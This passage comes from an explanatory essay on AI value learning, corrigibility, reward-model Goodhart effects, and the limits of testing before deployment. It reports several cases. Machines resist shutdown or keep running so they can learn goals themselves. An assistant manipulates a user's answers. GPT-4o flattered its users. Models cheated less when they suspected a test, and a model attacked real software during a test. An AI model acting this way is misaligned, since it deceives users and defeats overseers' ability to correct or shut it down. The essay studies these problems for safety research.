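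They also suggest a test for missing items. The robot first obeys several orders, ten in their experiment. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen to obey based only on what it inferred from that order. With their method of inference, a robot with a complete list would nearly always choose to obey. If this robot often would not choose to obey, its list is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying. In their simulations, a robot that used this test did better than one that didn't when items were missing, and just as well when none were.

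*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a robot could pass the test and still be dangerous. Suppose a programming error makes the assistant treat "pause the episode" and "turn everything off for the night" as one action, which it always carries out by pausing. When Ana orders it to turn everything off, it believes she has ordered that one action and finds her perfectly predictable. It passes the test, starts to act on its own judgement, and pauses the television every night instead of turning everything off. If it confused its own shutdown with another action in the same way, it could ignore shutdown orders forever.

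In Carey's main example, a risky action is worth 2 to people in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. One machine in ten has a plus sign where a minus sign should be, so it values the −50 outcome at 54. This machine chooses the risky action whatever it learns from people, and ignores an order to shut down. Such errors lead to the −50 outcome in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average value by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the overall average is negative, and people would be better off without any of the machines, whatever orders they gave.

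Now suppose every machine has a shutdown command that overrides its reasoning. People can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This works until the faulty machine finds a way to avoid situations where the command is available. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine that has a slight incentive to preserve the module even when its values are wrong. He thinks such a machine can be built, but doesn't describe how.

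### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision. Over a longer period, the machine could also keep running, learn what people want by observing them, and then pursue it without their help. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an Arbital entry, argues that this undermines the case for uncertainty.

A machine that is unsure which goal is right may still resist being shut down if it expects to learn the goal later. Suppose it considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. Guessing now will achieve 30 if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong, for an average of 10. If the machine lets people shut it down, they will pursue the right goal themselves and achieve 15, so it should choose shutdown over guessing. But if it can stay on, watch people until it knows the goal, and then achieve 30, it will prefer to do that.

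This might be acceptable if the machine did end up with the right goal, but its rule for learning may be wrong. Ana's assistant assumes that she usually takes the better option, so ten thousand evenings of records could leave it nearly certain that watching is better for her. If she then tried to switch it off for starting too many episodes, it could treat this as one of the occasional slips that its model of her predicts. The assistant would be uncertain only about what its rule leaves open. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a magazine-style account of the dispute, illustrates this with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is.

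A designer can't fix this by making the remaining uncertainty impossible to resolve. If the machine can't learn anything about its goal from what people do, it has no reason to defer to them. It will average the possible goals and pursue the result as if it were a fixed goal. The entry suggests that people need a machine that can believe its own way of learning is flawed, even after it has taken that flaw into account. Nobody had worked out how to build one when the entry appeared.

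A defender of assistance games can reply that this objection is about starting with the wrong rule. If the machine gave some probability to the right goal and learned correctly from the evidence, it would resist shutdown only when shutdown would be bad for people. That is true, but it means uncertainty reduces the harm from a bad rule only while the machine remains uncertain about the right things. This could still be valuable, because real systems never see all the evidence, and a few years of deference would give researchers time to improve the rule.

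Other replies modify the assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special kind of assistance game. Each action includes a decision about whether to shut down, and people communicate their wish for a shutdown along with their other preferences. The two sets of preferences must be independent, so that what people want done has no effect on whether they want the machine off. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one thing can make up for a loss of another, so a designer could rank obeying a shutdown command above any amount of useful work. For shutdown, this replaces inference with a fixed priority, which makes sense if people are better at recognising a dangerous machine than at judging everyday matters.

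### A robot that expects to be taught

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's reply, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), comes closer to the original idea. It identifies a class of games in which a robot becomes easy to correct if it assumes people choose their actions partly to inform it.

In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks and have two blocks left to place. In shape A, both go at the side. In shape B, one goes at the side and the other on top. Suppose the robot gives shape A a probability of 0.2 at the start, and the person places a block at the side. Someone building A would always do this, and someone building B would do it half the time, since either order works. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A rises to

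0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot therefore puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person had started with the top block, the robot would have put the last one at the side and still completed B. Someone who wants A cannot get it, whatever they choose. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below 1/3.

The other robot reasons one step further. Someone who wants B and thinks about how the first robot interprets moves would start with the top block, because that leaves no doubt about the shape. So the robot concludes that a block at the side means A, and puts its own block at the side too. The person can now get either shape without any extra penalty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signal and sending that signal carries no penalty.

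This improves on the first robot if people really do choose blocks as signals. If they don't, someone who wants B will still start at the side half the time, and the second robot will build A. With the starting probabilities above, the robots build the wrong shape this often:

| Robot's assumption | Person places blocks without trying to signal | Person chooses blocks to signal |
|---|---|---|
| People aren't signalling | 20% | 20% |
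| People are signalling | 40% | 0% |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the worry that such robots depend heavily on whether people mean to teach them. They reply that the second robot is more responsive to people's actions whether or not its model is accurate, so people have more control over what happens. This is a good reason to prefer it, because people can learn how it responds. But the designer still has to decide what a block at the side means, and then tell users or hope they work it out.

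### Steering the evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine doesn't try to change what people show it. Yudkowsky describes a machine that will pursue one goal if a future signal is 1 and another if it is 2. If the first goal is easier to achieve, the machine has an incentive to make the signal 1. Suppose an assistant will maximise Ana's hours of sleep if she says at breakfast that she wants more rest, and the number of episodes she watches if she says she enjoys her evenings. Starting episodes is easier than making someone sleep, so the assistant might mention her favourite character just before asking about her evenings, to encourage her to say she enjoys them.

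Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, analyses this incentive with an example borrowed from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. A machine is split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can ask its programmers which is right before it acts. Suppose it judges its future actions by its present values, which give each cake or death a value of a half. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability:

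0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 1

If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it judged its future actions by the values it will have when it acts, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask.

Even with this correction, the machine won't ask if it already knows that the answer will be "cake". Asking would leave it with one cake, worth 1, while not asking lets it choose three deaths, still worth 1.5. Armstrong proposes a rule called *conservation of expected ethics*. No action may change the probability that the machine expects, on average, to give each goal after learning. If it is certain that the programmers will answer "cake", it must value cake now. If it thinks "cake" and "death" are equally likely answers, asking may make it certain of either, because the average is still 50%. The rule must also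 hold given any fact about the world, or the machine could avoid learning things like "the right goal is the harder one".

Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg defined two related conditions for a learning process in 2020. The process is *unriggable* if the machine's actions can't shift the expected result of learning towards any goal. It is *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts about the world that the machine discovers rather than creates. They proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse is true if the machine considers a rich enough range of possible worlds.

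Suppose an assistant learns what Ana wants by asking either her brother or her flatmate, who always disagree about her. If it has no idea which of them would say she wants sleep, it can't steer the expected answer, so the process is unriggable. But the process isn't uninfluenceable, because the assistant's choice of whom to ask still determines the answer. If the assistant might find out before asking which of them would say she wants sleep, it can also rig the result.

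Learning only from records made before the assistant arrived would satisfy both conditions, but it would prevent Ana from correcting the assistant later. Most feedback people give depends on what a machine has just done, so some influence is hard to avoid. Satisfying the conditions also doesn't make the rule correct. An assistant that learned only from old records would be uninfluenceable even if it wrongly concluded that Ana wants the opposite of whatever she chose.

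Armstrong also proposes making a machine indifferent to changes in its values. An adjustment to its utility cancels whatever it expects to gain or lose by switching goals, so it has no reason to encourage or prevent the switch. But it also has no reason to protect the mechanism that lets people change its values, and it will sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. The designer must still decide which changes are legitimate, since the machine should resist a stranger who tries to change its values.

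### Asking better questions

A machine that doesn't try to steer the answers still has to ask about the right things and interpret the replies. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that learns to carry coffee from a person's demonstrations. The person always keeps the cup upright but carries it past a laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations can't show which, because the cup would move the same way in either case.

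The robot looks for features that vary a lot across the demonstrations, uses a language model to discard those that seem irrelevant to the task, and tells the person which ones it is uncertain about. The person then gives more demonstrations with those features in mind. In simulations and a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the intended reward better than asking at random or passively collecting more demonstrations.

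Demonstrations take effort, so in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) the robot showed two possible movements and asked which was better. It kept what it had learned about the well-demonstrated features, discarded what it had inferred about the neglected ones, and chose questions about those. After five questions in simulation, it did 13% better on average than a standard method. In a study of 12 people, choosing questions this way and telling people which feature to focus on each helped, and doing both helped most.

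However, the robot now has a more elaborate human model, which assumes that someone asked to focus on the distance to the laptop ignores everything else when answering. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without help. In some simulations, performance peaked after a few of these focused questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to trade one feature off against another. Similarly, asking Ana to think about tiredness when she compares two evenings could reveal that she dislikes being tired, but not whether she would give up an episode to avoid it.

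The researchers also gave the participants their goals, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop, which let them check whether the robot had recovered the right reward. This fairly tests whether the questions uncover a goal that people have clearly in mind. But Ana might not have a settled view until the assistant asks, and the features it mentions could influence the view she forms. The assistant also can't ask about anything missing from its list of features, such as her promise to her sister.

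### Following instructions or norms instead

Instead of inferring preferences, a designer could have the machine do as people tell it. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, has treated instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Relying on instructions avoids many of the problems with behaviour. An instruction to "turn the television off at ten" is fairly clear, unlike Ana's late nights.

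Even if an instruction is ordinarily a good signal of what someone values, the machine still needs a meta-rule for recognising the unusual cases in which it is a bad one. Taking instructions literally is also a choice. Milli and colleagues mention "Do What I Mean" systems from 1970, which corrected programmers' errors by guessing what they meant. Few people would want a machine to carry out an obvious typing mistake, but a machine that corrects mistakes needs a theory of what counts as one.

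Instructions can also conflict, as Ana's timer and her override do. Always following the latest instruction favours what Ana wants in the evening, while letting her give instructions that bind her later favours what she wants in the morning. The designer must also decide whose instructions count when Ana's flatmate wants to watch something. These choices are easier to explain to Ana than a figure for β, and she could change the setting herself, although the assistant would need a rule for whether she could change it at ten at night.

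Another alternative is to follow standards of conduct. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet the norms appropriate to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. Many human jobs work this way. A hotel receptionist who makes a wake-up call and hears the guest mumble "leave me alone" doesn't need a theory of the guest's true preferences if the hotel's policy is to ring once more after five minutes and then stop.

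Norms need interpretation as well. Someone has to decide which role an assistant has, who takes part in the negotiation, and what to do in cases nobody foresaw. If the norm is that assistants should respect the limits people set for themselves, someone still has to decide whether Ana's timer is a firm limit or just a reminder. People will also judge a proposed norm partly by what they think is good for those it affects, which brings back some of the disagreement about mistakes.

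But people can agree on a norm without settling that disagreement. They might decide that when someone overrides a limit they set for themselves, the assistant should wait two minutes, ask once more, and then do what that person says. People who think Ana is too strict in the mornings and people who think she gives in at night could both accept this, and Ana could read the norm before she bought the assistant.

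## Can the rule be checked before deployment?

Ana can read a norm about overrides and decide whether she likes it. A company that has instead trained an assistant on data about how thousands of people spend their evenings needs other ways to find the assistant's mistakes before selling it. The company doesn't know what those people really want, so it can only test the assistant's conclusions indirectly.

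### Four common tests

The usual test in machine learning is to set some data aside, fit a model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the data set aside. This test finds bad forecasts. Suppose an assistant predicts that Ana will watch on 80% of evenings, and she watches on 38 of the 40 Fridays that the designer set aside. If the forecast were right, the chance of her watching on at least 38 of them would be less than 1%, so the forecast is clearly wrong for Fridays.

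But this test can't separate rules that predict the same behaviour. For instance, it can't show whether a tired day has a value of −3.22 for Ana and she gives that half its weight, or has a value of −1.61 and she gives it full weight. These two accounts lead to opposite advice for work nights.

A designer can also check whether the meta-rule recovers the known rewards of simulated people, as Shah and colleagues did, but this test covers only the biases the designer thought to simulate. If Shah and colleagues had left out the simulated people who made random errors, the exact algorithm that assumes perfect rationality would have looked reliable.

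Asking people the same question again, or in different words, shows which of their answers are stable. The designer can also describe the same evenings to the assistant in several ways and check that it reaches the same conclusion. Neither check finds a mistake that is made consistently. If Ana says every morning for a month that she wants to be in bed by ten, her answers are consistent, and so is an assistant that always trusts them, but the assistant may still be wrong to ignore what she says at night.

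Finally, the designer can show Ana what the assistant would do and ask whether she approves. This quickly exposes the most implausible interpretations. An assistant that believed she wanted the opposite of whatever she chose would send her to bed on Fridays, and she would object. But this check relies on her approval, which raises the same questions as her other choices. She may approve of the ten o'clock limit when asked at breakfast but reject it at half past ten that night, so the result depends on when the designer asks. If paid raters judge the assistant instead, the result depends on what they think of late nights.

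| Mistake in the assistant | Does predicting unseen evenings find it? | Do simulated people? | Does repeating questions? | Does Ana's verdict on its decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats Fridays like work nights | Yes | If the simulated people have days off | No | If she judges a Friday |
| Overlooks that she neglects tomorrow | No | If the designer simulates that bias | No | Depends on when she judges |
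| Takes a passing mood for a lasting preference | If the unseen evenings include other moods | If the simulated people have moods | Yes | If she judges more than once |
| Doesn't know about her promise to her sister | Only if the promise affects her choices | No | No | If a decision would break the promise |

Using several tests together helps, but all four could miss the second mistake. A designer who hasn't thought of the bias won't simulate it, and Ana's verdict could go either way.

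### A driving test for values

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) presents a more exact test and compares it to a driving test that a person could give to any robot. The test assumes that the person and the robot both score outcomes by adding up the same features, each multiplied by a weight. For Ana, the features might be episodes watched and tired days.

For every situation, the tester works out which choices are best under the person's reward function, then subtracts the features that each worse choice leads to from the features that each best choice leads to. These differences form the rows of a table, Δ. If w′ is the list of the robot's weights, the robot passes when every entry of Δw′ is above zero. This means the robot's weights must score every best choice higher than every worse one.

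In the account where an episode is worth 3 to Ana and a tired day takes away 3.22, her best plan is to watch on Fridays and go to bed on work nights. Let p be the value the assistant gives to an episode and c the amount it subtracts for a tired day.

| Evening | Best choice | Extra episodes | Extra tired days | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | Watch | 1 | 0 | p > 0 |
| Work night | Bed | −1 | −1 | c > p |

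An assistant with p = 1 and c = 2 passes because its numbers always lead to the decision that is best for Ana, even though they differ from hers. An assistant with zero for both fails, as it should, because it would be indifferent to what she did.

Suppose the tester believes the other account, in which a tired day lowers Ana's utility by 1.61. The condition for work nights becomes p > c, and an assistant that keeps her up passes. The test works correctly in both cases, because it is meant to check whether the assistant agrees with the tester's statement of what Ana wants. The tester still needs a meta-rule to produce that statement.

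The test also requires a robot that always does what is best by its own reward function, and a way to find out that function. Brown and colleagues prove that it's enough to learn the weights directly, to learn the rewards or long-term values of enough states, or to ask the robot which of two courses of action it prefers. They also prove that watching the robot's actions is not enough, because no finite number of observed actions can make a tester certain about a robot that might act at random. For example, a robot that chooses correctly 99% of the time would answer 100 questions without a mistake in about 37% of attempts.

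A tester who can accept small losses doesn't need the robot's reward to match the person's exactly. If the two differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, the person loses at most ε in total when the robot follows its own reward. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the robot's reward can be wrong by up to 0.05 in every state. Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments can be enough to check a robot for every environment with the same states and rewards, provided the tester can build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

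In a simulated driving task with a simulated person, the method's best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a small pilot using the researchers' own preferences, the best accuracy was 72%. The researchers decided which reward functions were actually good by judging whether the driving each one produced seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it doesn't cover situations that sensible driving rarely leads to.

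### Why an accurate reward can still mislead

Chatbot developers can't check a reward model in every state, so they usually measure its accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs. They then train the chatbot to get the highest score it can from the reward model, which may lead it to produce answers unlike any in the set.

Suppose Ana has eight hours each night for watching, sleeping and looking at her phone. An hour of watching is worth 1 to her, an hour of sleep is worth 2, and an hour on her phone is worth nothing. The assistant has learned the values of watching and sleep the wrong way round. It changes her evenings in the direction that raises its learned reward fastest, which at first means adding two hours of watching for every extra hour of sleep.

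| Stage | Hours watching | Hours asleep | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| No phone time left | 2.3 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Highest learned reward | 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

Both rewards rise while extra watching replaces phone time. Once that time is used up, more watching cuts into sleep, and the true reward falls below where it started. A designer who checked the assistant during the first stage would have seen it improving Ana's life.

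This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it geometrically. The results a machine can achieve form a shape with flat sides. Optimisation moves through the shape until it reaches a side, then slides along it, sometimes away from what people want. In 19.3% of their experiments, which used many small artificial environments with random rewards, the true reward rose and then fell. They also describe a way of stopping optimisation early that provably avoids the fall, but it requires some idea of how far the learned reward may be from the true one.

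*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a road traffic example in which a policy that optimizes average speed can leave commuters worse off than typical human driving does. Average speed looks like a good objective because, under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes.

To limit such harm, developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving far from the model they started with, as measured by the KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model an answer's score as its true value plus an error, and show that whether this penalty works depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

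If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any limit above zero on divergence from the original, some new model exceeds the target while staying within the limit. Suppose the original model's chance of giving an answer that scores above t is 1/t². A new model that gives such answers with probability 10/t raises its average score by at least 10, and the larger t is, the less it differs from the original. This doesn't happen if the scores are light-tailed, for example if the chance is exp(−t).

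| Score of the rare answers (t) | How often the new model gives them | Divergence, heavy-tailed | Divergence, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the high scores come from errors rather than real value, the new model can score extremely well and be no more useful than the original. An accuracy test on the original model's answers would probably miss the problem. In the first row, only one in a million of those answers scores that high, so a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one.

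The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets the true value grow without limit. The scores from two publicly available reward models looked mostly light-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors depend on the true value, so this more hopeful theorem may not apply.

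Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a chatbot far more slowly than a very inaccurate one. This happens if the accurate model gives almost the same score to every answer the chatbot is likely to produce, because the scores then give training little information about which answers are better. The result concerns slow training, not harm, but it gives developers another reason to test a reward model on the answers of the chatbot it will train.

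### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it more prone to flattering people. Most of the tests before release had missed this serious fault. The update was meant to make better use of people's feedback, the model's memory of its users and more recent data, and it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering people.

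Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on collections of test questions. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with those for the old one. Both gave good results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

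The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, there was clearly a problem with the model. It was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on much the same evidence. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings will produce a flattering model, and the people who test that model will give it a thumbs-up too. The expert testers instead judged the model by their own taste and by what OpenAI's Model Spec says about good behaviour. Their standard could also be wrong, but it wasn't biased towards flattery as the ratings were.

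OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. A shorter account written just after the withdrawal, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide, but relying on it is still a normative assumption, because someone who enjoys flattery might remain satisfied with it for years.

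### From testing to use

A system can also pass a test and then behave differently in use because circumstances have changed. Yudkowsky therefore wants a learned meta-rule to be short and readable. If the rule judged success by people's smiles, a reader could see the danger before any test revealed it. Nobody can read a reward model with billions of parameters in this way. A one-sentence instruction to a language model is readable, but it is only part of the rule, because the result also depends on how the model interprets it.

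If a designer can't read the rule, they have to predict the AI's future behaviour from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much can be predicted this way. It assumes that an AI does whatever its model of the world predicts will turn out best, and that this model is right about the effects of the AI's decisions in the tests.

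In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. In the tests, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%, and 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone to that level. Two world models fit the test results perfectly but make these predictions for the new patients:

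| World model | Patients A would help | Patients B would help | Treatment the AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

The tests don't show which model the AI has, so nobody can say which treatment it will choose. In this example, the hospital could rule out A only if two shares from the tests added up to more than 1. The first is the share of patients given B who had that blood pressure and got better. The second is the share of patients given A who had that blood pressure and didn't get better. Here the shares are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.6. Neither share can be larger than the share of patients with that blood pressure, so the new condition would have to be present in more than half of the tests.

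Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows something has changed and nobody can say how, an observer cannot rule out any decision the AI might make. Testing in several environments helps, because each one can exclude some world models. These results also assume that the observer can measure what the AI is trying to achieve. If the AI has learned a different goal and the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, past behaviour again rules nothing out. A designer studying an assistant therefore has some of the same difficulties as an assistant studying Ana.

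A further problem is that recent models can suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

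Another post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), measured such a change in a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one task, and its author calls the results very tentative. But if the effect is general, an assistant could respect Ana's limits when it thinks it is being tested and ignore them in her living room.

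Bad behaviour in a test remains useful evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

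### Releasing in stages

No test before release finds every problem, so a company can release a system to a few people, correct it, and then release it to more. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that real use helps it find subtle problems that its tests miss. Work by Bellot and colleagues also supports releasing in stages, because every new environment can make a system more predictable.

A large release can reveal rare harms that a small trial would probably miss. If an assistant seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 people has only about a 1% chance of including such a case. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, so a release to 1% of them would include about 50 such cases. But those 50 people would already have been harmed, so staged release makes sense only for errors that people can reverse or tolerate.

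An error can be reversed only if someone notices it in time. OpenAI recognised the flattery within a weekend, but an assistant that gradually made people sleep less might look successful for years, especially if the company judged it by how often people used it. Companies also use AI monitors that read other systems' actions and written reasoning. This monitoring is becoming less dependable, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

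The company must also be able to undo the change. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o and ran the model on its own computers, so it could replace the faulty version for everybody in about a day. It could not have done so if users had downloaded their own copies or if the model had interfered with the replacement. The replacement didn't undo anything people had already done on the faulty version's advice.

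A company also can't rely on users' complaints if the system has changed what they want. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob stopped complaining about conspiracy theories once he believed them. A company could guard against this by keeping a comparison group of users without the assistant and asking both groups the same questions months later. It would still have to decide what to do if Ana now watched more, slept less and said she was happier.

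Each stage also has to last long enough for any harm to appear before the next begins. If the assistant misjudges one evening, Ana misses an episode or loses an hour of sleep, and she can correct it the next day. If it misjudges every evening, the first clear sign might be that she loses her job. The company would therefore need to look for earlier signs, such as missed alarms. It would also need to keep the assistant from drastic actions, such as cancelling her meetings, until it had seen how people fared over many months.
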